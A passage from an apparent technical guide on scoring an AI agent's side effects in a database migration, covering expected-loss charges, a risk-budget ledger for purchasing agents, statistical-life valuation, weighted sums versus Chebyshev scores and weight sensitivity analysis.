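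Expected loss includes the other consequences, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose every wrong record costs $20 to restore and takes up an hour of the customer's time, which HHS values at about $20. Suppose also that one wrong record in 50 leads to a dispute costing $4,500, which adds $90 on average. The total is $130, which gives the team a justification for its $133. A critic can still object that disputes are more common, or that an hour of someone's evening is worth more than $20, but the team can investigate these objections.

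Expected loss works well for many small, independent harms, because the good and bad results average out. It is less suitable for a limit that the team must not exceed, because the actual total will often be higher than the expected one.

### Charging for a bad outcome

The alternative is to charge each action for a bad outcome instead of the average one. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes this for groups of agents that share a risk limit. The charge is the 95th percentile of the action's residual loss, which is what remains after every available refund, recovery or cancellation. A ledger outside the agents' control adds up the charges and blocks any action that would take the total over the limit.

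Mohammadi tested the idea on a simulated company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and a typical order was about $15,000. The company could tolerate a loss of $250,000 in a day. It could recover three-quarters of an order's value on average, so the mean residual loss was 25 cents on the dollar, and the 95th percentile loss was 52 cents. At one point a price alert made every agent a hundred times more likely to buy.

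When the agents had only individual limits, the company's losses exceeded what it could tolerate in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that limit. With the ledger, losses never exceeded the limit and averaged 48% of it. The average was 48% because a full ledger has charged 52 cents for every 25 cents actually lost.

The pricing test multiplied all the charges by the same factor. At half the correct charge, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. Half of 52 cents is 26 cents, almost exactly the average loss, so this result also shows how well a hard limit works when the charges are expected losses. At four times the correct charge, losses stayed within the limit, but the ledger let through only 5% of the value that the agents proposed to spend. Each dollar of an order then used up $2.08 of the budget, more than twice the most the company could lose on it.

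Mohammadi concludes that charges should err on the high side, because a manager soon notices when the ledger refuses orders, but nobody notices a charge that is too low until the money is gone. This argument is convincing for a ledger with one kind of loss. In the migration team's score, however, a high charge for records is also risky, because raising one weight lowers the others. The team can avoid this by keeping the whole score in dollars, where the budget of 0.20 is $2,667, and raising only the charge per record.

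Setting a separate rate for each type of action also allowed more work. On a mix of refundable and final orders, the ledger allowed 1.8 times as much value as a cap on the orders' face value did. The ratio fell to 1.2 as the types became more alike.

These results come from a simulation in which the correct charges were known, and Mohammadi acknowledges that this makes the method look safer than it would be with estimated charges. A team that has seen 20 wrong records can roughly estimate their average cost but knows very little about the 95th percentile.

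A percentile can also miss the worst harms. In the team's example, 98% of wrong records cost $40 and the other 2% cost $4,540. The table shows three possible charges, assuming disputes occur independently.

| Charge | One record | Ten records, charged separately | Ten records, charged together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $130 | $1,300 | $1,300 |
| 95th percentile | $40 | $400 | $4,900 |
| Average of the worst 5% | $1,840 | $18,400 | about $6,400 |

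For a single record, the 95th percentile is lower than the average, because disputes are too rare to affect the percentile. Ten records have an 18% chance of at least one dispute, so their 95th percentile is $4,900, while ten separate charges total only $400. Mohammadi mentions this defect and notes that the average of the worst cases doesn't have it. Separate charges based on that average can't total less than the charge for the whole group, though here they total almost three times that charge.

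### Losses that happen together

Adding separate charges works in the purchasing simulation because some orders turn out to be hard to cancel and others easy, so total losses stay well below the sum of the charges. This fails when one event affects many orders at once. In a further test, the price alert also reduced the average share the company could recover from 75% to 25%. Each dollar of a rushed order then lost 75 cents on average, but the charge was still 52 cents. Losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, although the ledger's total never exceeded it.

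A higher charge for the rushed orders would have solved this, but only if the ledger had applied it almost immediately. In a rush lasting 50 time steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the limit when the charge was delayed by five steps, and a ten-step delay was no better than doing nothing. Real agents may well act together in this way. Mohammadi analysed 38,452 runs from two public benchmarks and found that the outside actions an agent took depended far more on the task than on the individual agent.

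A weighted sum ignores whether errors are related, because it adds a fixed amount for each record. Suppose one faulty command changes ten records. Repairing them may take less work than repairing ten unrelated errors, because one script can fix them all. But if the backup lacks the table that holds them, the team loses all ten. The team could give errors with a common cause a separate penalty, based on the loss for the whole group.

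### Past approvals

A team that has run migrations before will have a history of decisions. Suppose an approver accepted five changed records to save $1,000 but refused ten for the same saving. If every changed record does the same harm, avoiding five is worth at most $1,000 and avoiding ten is worth more than $1,000, so avoiding one is worth between $100 and $200. The team's rate of $133 is in that range, but so is $190. If the approver later accepts eight changed records to save $1,000, the top of the range falls to $125, which rules out $133.

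This only works if the approver was responding to the records and the money. Economists face the same problem when they infer the value of safety from what people buy. The US Department of Transportation points out that bicycle helmets also differ in style and comfort, that buyers may misjudge the risk, and that a helmet's price may not equal what the extra safety is worth to them. Similarly, an approver may have said yes because a deadline was close, or without reading the list of changes. The team should keep a copy of what the approver saw and leave out approvals where something else influenced the decision.

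Even when inferred carefully, a rate based on past approvals reflects only the approver's preferences. An approver who accepts every request will appear to put a very low value on records, even if a wrong record costs customers a lot. Past approvals are more useful as a check on a rate that has some other basis. If the expected loss is $130 and the approvals imply $15, either the estimate is wrong or the approvals were careless.

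### Asking people what they would pay

When a harm has no price and no history, the team can ask people what they would pay to avoid it. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to reduce their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for one fewer expected death in the group.

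The migration team could do the same with its customers. If 1,000 customers each face a 1% chance that the agent will alter their record, it will alter about ten records. If they would pay an average of $1.33 each to remove the risk, the total is $1,330, or $133 per altered record.

A survey can cover harms that have no market price, and it can describe the risk accurately, which a helmet advertisement may not. But the answers are hypothetical and often fail a basic test. People should pay about half as much for half the reduction in risk, but the US Department of Transportation says such surveys haven't consistently produced amounts that rise in proportion to the risk. The team can run this test by asking a second group of customers about a reduction half as large. If they also answer $1.33, the implied value of a record doubles to $266, and the survey has probably measured a general wish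 for careful handling.

### The shadow price of a limit

A limit also implies an exchange rate, called its shadow price, which is the cost of tightening the limit by one unit. Suppose keeping the number of changed records to 20 takes at least $100 of extra checking, keeping it to 10 takes $1,100, and keeping it to 5 takes $2,600. Going from 20 to 10 then costs $100 per record avoided, and going from 10 to 5 costs $300. If avoiding a changed record is worth $133, it makes sense to tighten the limit to 10 but not to 5. A team that insists on 5 is acting as if avoiding each one were worth at least $300.

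A team can use the shadow price to find an inconsistency between a limit and a weight, but not to determine which of them is wrong. If the team picked the limit by intuition, using the shadow price to justify the weight would be circular. The shadow price is better evidence when the limit has an independent source, such as a contract or a physical shortage. In early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, on-demand chips were sold out, so a team that needed another hour of chip time often couldn't buy it at the listed price. If that hour would have been enough to run a check that saves $30 in repairs, it was worth $30 to the team, regardless of the listed price. A limit that the agent never reaches has a shadow price of zero.

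Shadow prices depend on the task, so the team would have to estimate them again for a migration with different tools. Estimating them also requires knowing both what a looser limit would gain and what it would risk. When Mohammadi doubled the purchasing budget, more of the rushed orders went through, but losses exceeded the company's tolerance in up to 33% of runs. Without knowing how much profit the extra orders would bring, the company couldn't tell whether they were worth the added risk. Doubling the budget is equivalent to halving every charge, which is why the result is so close to the 32% in the pricing test. A team that justifies its charges therefore needs to justify its budget too.

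### The value of a statistical life

The best-known official exchange rate is the value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to compare safety measures with their costs. It is the amount people would pay for many small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts it at $14.2 million in 2025 prices, a figure in effect since March 2026.

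The US Department of Transportation uses wages to estimate the value of preventing a death. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than otherwise similar safe ones, and statisticians estimate the difference. If workers earn an extra $1,420 a year for an additional 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the implied value is $14.2 million. For its 2013 guidance, the department identified 15 studies that used a complete national count of deaths at work. It kept nine and averaged their estimates to get $9.1 million in 2012 prices, and it has since raised the figure for inflation and growth in real incomes.

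This involved a lot of judgement. The studies the department rejected included two with estimates of $21.7 million and $36.2 million, which it considered implausibly high. Including those two would have raised the average to about $12.7 million. But the department published the list of studies and its reasons, so anyone who disagrees can recalculate the average, which they couldn't do with a figure that a committee had simply agreed on.

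Kearsley reports that HHS used a different review of the research and arrived at $14.1 million for 2026. The two figures are close, which can make them look more accurate than they are. HHS's own estimates range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. Economists have studied this rate for decades, so a migration team should expect at least as much uncertainty about the rate for a customer record. The team can still follow the same procedure by publishing its method, giving a high and a low figure, and updating both on a fixed date.

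### Harms that may have no common measure

Some people object that no procedure could produce such a rate, because the two things have no common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two versions of this idea from the philosopher James Griffin. In the first, trumping, any amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. In the second, discontinuity, the priority begins only once there is enough of one of them. For example, saving money might matter as much as accuracy until the team has covered its costs, after which no further saving would justify a wrong record.

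The usual reply is that every choice implies a rate, so refusing to state one hides it. This argument became public in January 2026, when the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing two air pollutants, fine particles and ozone. The EPA said its earlier figures had given the public "false precision and confidence", according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Critics said the agency now valued a life at zero. A spokesperson replied that clean air isn't worthless just because the agency doesn't price it, according to Lubin's *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life*.

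Uncertainty is a weak reason to drop a figure, because a range can show the uncertainty. The spokesperson's argument is stronger, and US law partly supports it. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* explains that the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set its air standards without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of better health. The standards still have a shadow price, because someone can calculate what the last life saved cost, but that price results from the decision and played no part in making it.

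A choice between a wrong record and $1,000 therefore shows only that the chooser preferred one of them on that occasion. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, argues that people can justifiably choose between options that can't be compared. If so, an observer can calculate an exchange rate from someone's decisions even if that person never had one.

A monitor, by contrast, has to apply a rule that somebody wrote before the run. In a weighted sum, a harm without a price adds nothing, so here the critics are right that it counts as zero. A team that thinks a harm can't be converted into money therefore shouldn't just leave it out. It can refer those cases to a person or give the harm its own limit. Mohammadi takes the second approach and allows a charge to be a vector, a list of separate amounts, when money, data loss, downtime and legal exposure can't be converted into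 one unit. The purchasing simulation didn't test this, since all its losses were in dollars.

Sometimes a comparison is difficult only because the question is incomplete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that a comparison makes no sense unless it specifies the respect in which things are being compared. Asking whether a wrong record is worse than $133 is vague because it leaves this out. The team can find out whether a wrong record costs the company more than $133 and, separately, whether customers would rather have the money. The two answers may differ.

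### Whether one choice binds the next

Suppose the agent asks the approver who accepted five records for $1,000 to accept ten for $2,000. If the harm per record is worth $200 or less, the approver should accept. There may be a good reason to refuse. Ten complaints on the same day might overwhelm the support desk, in which case each further record does more harm than the last and the value function should be a curve. Or these ten records might contain medical details. If the approver can't name any relevant difference, one of the two decisions was probably a mistake, and the team should reconsider both.

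An earlier rate therefore constrains a later choice only while the reason behind it still applies. A rate based on a $20 repair stops applying if the backup is missing, and one based on rental prices stops applying when those prices change. The value of a statistical life has similar limits. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would presumably pay about $5,000 to avoid five times that risk. But hardly anyone could pay $5 million to avoid a one-in-two risk, and the US Department of Transportation warns against using a constant value once the payment becomes a large part of a person's income.

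Some approvals shouldn't set a precedent. In Mohammadi's design, when a manager approves an order that would exceed the budget, the system charges it to a separate, audited account and leaves the ordinary budget unchanged. The migration team could do the same with emergency approvals, so that a single one doesn't lower the weight the score gives a record in every later run.

### Whose valuation counts

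If only the team sets the rate, it has an interest in setting it low, because the customers bear the harm from wrong records. A standard cost-benefit test doesn't solve this. As the EPA explains, a policy passes if those who gain could in principle compensate those who lose, even if they never do, and the test ignores how gains and losses are distributed.

When outsiders are harmed, their own valuation of the harm should normally count. It is fairer to ask customers what compensation they would accept for an incorrect record than what they would pay to keep it correct. Asking what they would pay treats a correct record as something they have to buy, though they already have a right to it, and gives less weight to those with less money. The team could test its rate by offering $133 to each affected customer. If most of them would rather have had the correct record, the rate is too low.

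An average can conceal large differences between customers. Suppose 90 out of 100 would accept $20 for a wrong record, and the other ten, whose records affect their medical care, would want $1,150. The average is $133, which is far too high for most customers and far too low for those ten. The US Department of Transportation uses one value for everybody regardless of age or income, partly as a matter of policy, and equal treatment is a good reason not to count a poorer customer's record for less. But a mistake would hurt the ten customers more than the others, so the team should count medical records as a separate deviation, with a charge that those customers have had a say in.

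## Trade-offs that no set of weights can select

Even a well-justified exchange rate can make a reasonable option impossible to select. If the score gives every changed record the same fixed weight, some ways of doing the job will never get the best score, whatever that weight is.

### Three ways to finish the migration

Suppose the agent has one batch of old customer records left to move, and its software tends to alter these records by mistake. It can finish in three ways:

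| Option | Extra money | Records changed outside the task |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | 50 |
| B | $2,000 | 0 |
| C | $1,100 | 28 |

In A, the agent moves the batch without extra checks. In B, the agent spends money checking every record, and in C, it spends money checking some of them. Everything else is the same.

All three options are Pareto-optimal, which means no other available option is at least as good on every deviation and better on at least one. A is the cheapest, B changes the fewest records, and C costs less than B and changes fewer records than A. An option that cost $1,200 and changed 30 records would not be Pareto-optimal, because C costs less and changes fewer records.

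The team could have good reasons to want C. Perhaps the support desk can correct about 30 records before customers notice, and the project has $1,500 left. A would then overwhelm the desk, and B would exceed the budget.

With straight-line value functions, the weighted sum adds a fixed price for each changed record to the money spent:

| Price of a record | A | B | C | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
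| $20 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,660 | A |
| $35 | $1,750 | $2,000 | $2,080 | A |
| $40 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,220 | A and B |
| $45 | $2,250 | $2,000 | $2,360 | B |
| $133 | $6,650 | $2,000 | $4,824 | B |

A has the best weighted sum if a record is worth less than $40, and B has the best if it is worth more. At $40, A and B tie and C is $220 worse. C beats A only if a record is worth more than $50, and it beats B only if a record is worth less than about $32, so it can't beat both at any price. C is an unsupported option, meaning that it is Pareto-optimal but no weights in a weighted sum will select it.

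This limits what a group can achieve by averaging its members' weights. The database's owner valued a record at $133 and the finance manager valued it at $20, so the owner's weights select B and the manager's select A. The four averages of their values ranged from $35 to $77, and each of these also selects A or B, although C is the obvious compromise.

A budget has the same problem. C always scores worse than at least one of A and B, so any budget that lets the agent choose C also lets it choose one of the extremes.

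### A straight line touching the set of options

We can see why on a chart with extra money along the bottom and changed records up the side. A is at the top left, B is at the bottom right, and the ideal is the corner where both are zero. All combinations with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the price of a record sets the line's slope. To find the best option, we start at the ideal corner and slide the line outward, without tilting it, until it touches an option.

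At $40 a record, the line touches both A and B. At a cost of $1,100, the line is at 22.5 records, but C has 28. C is 5.5 records above the line, or $220 at $40 each. If the price changes, the line tilts and touches only A or only B.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same procedure for any number of objectives, with a flat surface in place of the line. If we stretched a rubber band around all the options, the surface could first touch them only where the band faces the ideal corner. No set of weights can select an option behind that part of the band.

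*A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) is the classic statement of the problem and gives a geometrical argument of this kind. Das and Dennis also explain a second drawback, which is that evenly spaced weights may produce options that bunch together in some places and leave gaps in others, even when a weighted sum can reach every option.

With A, B and C, the gap is as wide as it can be. Suppose the score covers only money and records. With a weight of 0.49 on records and 0.51 on money, a changed record counts as much as about $38, and the agent chooses A. With the weights swapped, a changed record counts as much as about $42, and the agent chooses B. Changing each weight by 0.02 therefore moves the agent from 50 changed records and no extra spending to no changed records and $2,000 of extra spending. A team that adjusts the weights by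 trial and error will find A too harmful and B too expensive, and may conclude that no option lies between them.

*Adaptive weighted-sum method for bi-objective optimization* (Kim and de Weck, 2005) describes a method that first finds some options with ordinary weights, then adds constraints that force the search into the gaps those weights left.

### Why the middle option is a poor buy

Switching from A to C avoids 22 changed records for $1,100, or $50 each. Switching from C to B avoids the other 28 for $900, or about $32 each. Anyone willing to pay $50 per record for the first switch would also pay $32 per record for the second, so a buyer who places the same value on every avoided record never chooses C.

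Costs follow this pattern when there is a fixed cost at the start. Here the agent might spend about $393 writing a checking script and then about $32 on each record it checks and saves. In C it pays for the whole script but saves only 22 records with it. Setting up a test server or hiring a specialist has the same effect.

The cost per record can also rise, for example if the agent corrects the easiest errors first. If C cost only $800, the first 22 records would cost about $36 each and the other 28 about $43 each. The weighted sum would then select C at any price between those two figures.

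So passing over C is right if every wrong record does the same harm and every dollar matters equally. At the team's rate of $133, going from C to B means paying $900 to avoid $3,724 of harm. The weighted sum is wrong about C only if the harm per record varies, for example if the thirty-first wrong record does much more harm than the first because the support desk can't cope.

### Three rules that select C

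Setting a limit, taking a weighted maximum and squaring the harms can each select C. The table uses the original ranges of $2,000 and 50 records, so weighting money and records at 0.5 each is equivalent to $40 a record. Lower scores are better.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.555 |
| Lowest cost with at most 30 records | Not allowed | $2,000 | $1,100 |
| Weighted maximum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
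| Sum of squared harms | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The limit-based rule, which specialists call the epsilon-constraint method, minimises one deviation and caps the others:

minimise x₁ subject to x₂ ≤ L,

where x₁ is extra money, x₂ is the number of changed records and L is the limit. Unlike a gate, whose purpose is to stop unacceptable harm, L can simply be a way of asking for a particular compromise. Any limit from 28 to 49 selects C.

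Somebody still has to choose the limit, and a limit of 27 selects B. In another migration, a limit of 30 may be impossible to meet. Harm below the limit is also ignored, so an option that cost $1,101 and changed no records would lose to C by a dollar. The team could fix this by putting a price on each record changed within the limit, but C then wins only if that price is below about $32. At $133, the limit rules out A and the sum selects B.

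The weighted maximum, or Chebyshev score, counts only the largest weighted deviation:

S = max(w₁v₁, w₂v₂, …, wₙvₙ).

The general version measures each deviation relative to the best level that any option achieves, which is normally zero in a deviation score. C scores 0.28, the larger of 0.5 × 0.56 for records and 0.5 × 0.55 for money. It wins with any weight on money from 0.36 to 0.64.

A weighted maximum can select any Pareto-optimal option, given suitable weights. To select C, the team can divide 1 by each of C's scaled deviations and rescale the results to add up to 1. With these weights, C's weighted deviations for money and records are equal. Another option could score lower only by being better than C on both, which is impossible if C is Pareto-optimal.

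But these weights are no longer exchange rates, because improving anything except the worst deviation doesn't lower a weighted maximum. With equal weights, C could cost $1,120 instead of $1,100 and still score 0.28. An option that changed 28 records and cost only $500 would also score 0.28, although it is plainly better. The usual remedy is to break ties by adding a very small multiple of the ordinary sum.

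A weighted maximum is also harder to minimise when an agent has to plan many steps. With a sum, a planner can discard the higher-scoring of two partial plans that lead to the same point, because the remaining steps add the same amount to both. With a maximum, it may have to keep both, because later steps that add mostly to one kind of harm can change which plan scores lower. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for planning a robot arm's movements. An exact solver for the weighted maximum took 1,048 seconds on average, while the paper's approximate method took 2.7 seconds, with a mean error of about 1%. A team with three written options doesn't have this problem, because it can work out the scores by hand.

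The third rule squares each scaled deviation before adding:

S = w₁v₁² + w₂v₂² + … + wₙvₙ².

This is still a weighted sum, but it uses the earlier steepening value function instead of a straight line. It favours C because two moderate harms have smaller squares than one extreme harm. The team should use it only if harm accelerates this way, because squaring gives small harms almost no weight. The exchange rate also varies, from about $40 a record at C to about 40 cents when an agent has spent $1,900 and changed one record.

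Squaring the deviations can also miss options. Suppose the only option between A and B cost $1,500 and changed 36 records. Its scaled deviations would be 0.75 and 0.72, with squares of 0.56 and 0.52. Both squares are above 0.5, the average of A and B on each deviation, so no weights on the squares would select this option. A weighted maximum with equal weights would select it, and so would a limit of 40 changed records.

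### How far a sum can be from a weighted maximum

A team that wants the weighted maximum might still use an ordinary sum because it is easier to compute. Kalavadia and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting error. With n deviations and the same weights, the weighted maximum of the option the sum selects is at most n times the lowest possible. The proof has three steps, which we can follow with A and C:

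1. The largest of several weighted deviations can't be more than their total. A's weighted maximum and its weighted sum are both 0.50.
2. The sum selects the option with the lowest total, so A's total of 0.50 can't be more than C's, which is 0.555.
3. C's total has two parts, so it can't be more than twice the larger part, which is 2 × 0.28 = 0.56.

A's weighted maximum is 1.8 times C's, close to the worst possible ratio of 2. With the migration team's four deviations, the ratio could approach 4. Changing the weights in the sum wouldn't help here, because the sum can select only A or B, and each has a weighted maximum of 0.50. Kalavadia and colleagues show that in larger planning problems, even finding the weights that come closest is computationally hard.

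### A coin flip beats C on average

Research on multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains agents to pursue several goals at once, adds a qualification. If the agent flips a coin to choose between A and B, it spends $1,000 and changes 25 records on average, which is better than C on both counts.

For a company that runs 1,000 similar migrations and cares only about the totals, C is wasteful. Choosing C every time costs $1.1 million and changes 28,000 records, while alternating between A and B costs $1 million and changes 25,000.

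The coin flip also gives a quick proof that C is unsupported. Under any weights, a weighted sum scores the average outcome halfway between A and B. C is worse than the average outcome on both deviations, so it scores above that halfway point, and at least one of A and B must score lower than C.

Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, cite a general result of this kind. In a standard class of problems, the average outcomes that agents can achieve form a convex set, which has no dents where unsupported options could lie. This depends on letting agents randomize their choices. If an agent must always make the same choice in the same situation, the dents can remain.

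But no single migration changes 25 records. Each one changes either 50 or none, so half the time the support desk is overwhelmed and the other half the project overspends. Whether the coin flip is better than C therefore depends on when the team takes the average. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two methods:

- **Scoring the average outcome** means averaging the raw deviations over many runs and then applying the score: S(average of x).
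- **Averaging the scores** means applying the score to each run and then averaging the results: average of S(x).

With straight-line value functions, a weighted sum gives the same answer either way. The other rules don't:

| Rule, with equal weights | C | Coin flip, scoring the average outcome | Coin flip, averaging the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.555 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weighted maximum | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
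| Squared harms | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| At most 30 records | Passes with 28 | Passes with 25 | Half the runs fail |

Vamplew and colleagues recommend averaging the scores when each run matters in itself, and scoring the average outcome when only the long-run average matters. A one-off migration is the first kind of case, because its customers experience only the outcome of that run. With averaged scores, C does better than the coin flip under both the weighted maximum and the squared harms.

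A team that repeats a migration many times may be able to average some deviations across runs but not others. If one company pays every bill, savings in one run offset extra spending in another. But if each migration affects different customers, changing fewer records in one run doesn't make up for changing more in another. The team could then limit average spending over the year but limit changed records in every run.

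The distinction also matters when an agent behaves differently from run to run. If an evaluator averages the raw deviations before scoring them, an agent that swings between A and B will look better than one that reliably delivers C. A report should therefore include each run's score, or at least the number of runs that exceeded each limit.

An agent that learns from a non-linear score also has to keep track of its history, because how much the next changed record adds to the score depends on what has already happened. Vamplew and colleagues point out that standard learning methods assume rewards simply add up over time. They suggest including the rewards received so far in the information the agent uses to choose its next action.

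### What weighted sums missed in experiments

The clearest demonstration uses Deep Sea Treasure, a small game in which a submarine looks for treasure and the more valuable treasures take more steps to reach. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, used a version with ten Pareto-optimal solutions, arranged so that a weighted sum should find only the two extremes. They trained agents with 11 sets of weights and repeated the experiment ten times.

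| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev score | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| All ten solutions | 10 | 801.84 |

For each situation and action, Pareto Q-learning stores a set of possible trade-offs instead of combining the goals into one score. It discards a trade-off only if another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. This takes a lot of memory, so Shah and Jeewa couldn't use it in their second, larger game.

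Hypervolume, a common summary of a solution set's quality, measures how much of the space of possible results the set matches or beats. The weighted sum found only two of the ten solutions but still got 97% of the maximum hypervolume, so a team that looked only at this figure would hardly notice that all the middle solutions were missing.

The Chebyshev score did much worse than it could in theory. One possible reason is that 11 evenly spaced sets of weights are too few to find ten solutions. Another is that the learning method uses estimates that assume additive rewards. Shah and Jeewa note that the method may not converge to a Pareto-optimal solution with this score. They also saw agents find solutions during training and later lose them.

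In the second game, an agent collected three kinds of objects, and the weighted sum did better than the Chebyshev score, finding 12 solutions rather than 9 and reaching a hypervolume of 71 rather than 49. Nobody knows the full set of solutions for this game, so we can't tell how many both methods missed. Still, although the Chebyshev score can in principle select every option, an agent using it evidently won't always learn to reach more of them.

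The theoretical advantage of the weighted maximum is much easier to see when a planner searches for the best option directly instead of learning by trial and error. Kalavadia and colleagues planned routes for a robot through a cluttered room, using 2,000 random sets of weights. With two goals, a short route and a safe distance from obstacles, the weighted sum found 15 different Pareto-optimal routes and the weighted maximum found 69. Only the weighted maximum found certain balanced routes that passed between the obstacles. When they added a third goal, avoiding risky areas, the weighted sum found 37 routes and the weighted maximum found 74.

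The extra routes were often similar to one another, so the practical difference was smaller than the difference in counts. The routes' measured coverage of the trade-off space rose from 0.68 to 0.77 with two goals, but only from 0.77 to 0.79 with three.

Fixed costs can make a Chebyshev score fail too. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that divide a city's resources among competing needs. In one problem, a need brought no reward until the agent had produced more than five units for it. The agents used a smoothed Chebyshev score, which handles dents better than a weighted sum does, but they often stopped short of the threshold and wasted the resources. The equivalent in the migration would be paying for half of the checking script.

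### Where changing the formula didn't help

Some non-linear scores work on paper but fail when developers use them to train an agent. Ambadkar and colleagues tried four of them with PPO, a common training method that limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour. They report the failures in words, without measurements:

- **A smooth maximum** was either so smooth that it behaved like a weighted sum or so sharp that one goal took over each update and training became unstable.
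- **A bonus for approaching a target trade-off** was the same for every action in a given situation, so it didn't tell the agent which action to take.
- **Weights that rose for whichever goal was doing worst** magnified errors in the agent's early estimates.
- **A mixed rule**, non-linear only when PPO wasn't limiting the update, changed the balance between goals abruptly.

Their explanation is that PPO's limit on updates assumes fixed weights. If the weights shift with the agent's results, the limit is too loose for some goals and too tight for others.

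Ambadkar and colleagues got better results with an ordinary weighted sum by processing each goal separately during training and applying the weights at the end. In their tests, adding the goals together early cancelled 50–65% of the learning signal, because an action that helped one goal often hurt another. In a walking task with a simulated humanoid, their method, together with a term that encouraged varied behaviour, gave almost twice the hypervolume of the best rival. In such tasks, poor training can evidently harm results more than a weighted sum's inability to reach some options. They accept, though, that their method would still find only the extremes in Deep Sea Treasure.

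Another approach is to adjust the training signal as the agent learns. Lu and colleagues did this while training a language model to solve maths problems accurately, briefly and clearly. One of their methods keeps the user's weights but increases the reward after the model reaches a new Pareto-optimal result. Compared with fixed weights alone, it improved the averages for all three goals in four of nine comparisons and worsened at least one in the other five.

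These training problems don't arise when an evaluator scores finished runs or chooses between written plans. The team can apply a weighted maximum to A, B and C without training anything.

There may also be no trade-offs that a weighted sum would miss. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite a coding agent's harness (the prompts, tools and control code that surround its language model) over several generations, aiming for code that worked and was secure. They used Chebyshev scores with several sets of weights so that the search would keep different trade-offs.

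It found hardly any trade-offs between function and security, and better harnesses often improved both. On one benchmark, two harnesses were Pareto-optimal after the second generation, but in the third a single harness was at least as good as every other on both goals. On another benchmark, two remained. When there are two goals and only two Pareto-optimal options, each option is the best on one goal, so a weighted sum can select either.

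The results for the scoring rules fit this. The figures are the share of 30 tasks on which the agent's code was both working and secure, so one task is worth 3.3 points:

| Method | Working and secure |
|---|---|
| No rewriting | 46.7% |
| Minimum security level as a hard limit | 60.0% |
| Chebyshev score alone | 63.3% |
| Weighted sum | 70.0% |
| Chebyshev score with two other improvements | 76.7% |

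The weighted sum beat the plain Chebyshev score by two tasks. The full method beat the weighted sum by two more, but the paper is inconsistent about why. According to the main text, the weighted-sum run also had the two other improvements, so the scoring rule would explain the lead. According to an appendix, the rule alone doesn't explain it. The hard limit showed the defect described above. Security rose only from 56.7% to 60.0%, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the fact that the rule gives no credit for improvement beyond the minimum.

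Before changing its formula, a team can check whether its own options include any that a weighted sum would miss:

1. List the realistic options and remove any that another option beats.
2. If there are two deviations, put the options in order of cost and divide the extra cost of each step by the harm it avoids.
3. If the cost per unit of harm falls from one step to the next, the option between those steps is unsupported. Remove it and check the remaining ones again.
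4. If there are more than two deviations, look for a mix of other options whose average is better on every deviation. A spreadsheet's solver can do this.

If this turns up an option like C, the team should ask whether it would ever choose that option for a single run. If not, the weighted sum is good enough for this choice. If so, the team's reason will usually show which rule is right. For example, the team would use a limit if a support desk can handle 30 records, or a curve if the harm grows steadily worse with each record.

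## Testing how much the result depends on the weights

Run P scored 0.17 and run Q scored 0.18, so P ranks first by 0.01, the value of a single changed record. The weights came from swing points that the team gave in round numbers. A sensitivity analysis shows how far the weights can move before the result changes, and the simplest version takes a few minutes with a calculator.

### Switching points

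A switching point is the value of a weight at which two runs tie. To find the switching point for the records weight, the team raises that weight and shrinks the other three in proportion, so the total stays at 1. *A Practical Procedure for Customizable One-Way Sensitivity Analysis in Additive Value Models* describes this one-way test as the most common kind.

On records alone, Q is better by 0.18 for each unit of weight. On the other three deviations together, P is better by 0.10 at their combined weight of 0.50, or by 0.20 per unit. If r is the records weight, the runs tie when

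0.18r = 0.20(1 − r),

so r = 0.20 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.53. The team chose 0.50, so a very small increase puts Q ahead. The other weights have switching points too:

| Deviation | Weight now | Ranking reverses at | Same change in swing points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed records | 0.50 | 0.53 | 100 to 111 |
| Skipped steps | 0.30 | 0.29 | 60 to 56 |
| Extra money | 0.15 | 0.23 | 30 to 50 |
| Extra compute | 0.05 | 0.06 | 10 to 13 |

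The swing points are the easiest to judge. Hardly anyone can tell whether skipping four steps deserves 60 points or 56, so the ranking of P and Q depends on a difference the team can't perceive.

Shrinking the other weights in proportion is only one way to offset a larger weight for records. If the extra weight comes entirely from skipped steps, the ranking reverses when the weight for records reaches 0.515. Taking it all from compute instead increases P's lead, because P did worst on compute. The customizable version of the test lets decision-makers choose how to spread the change across the other weights.

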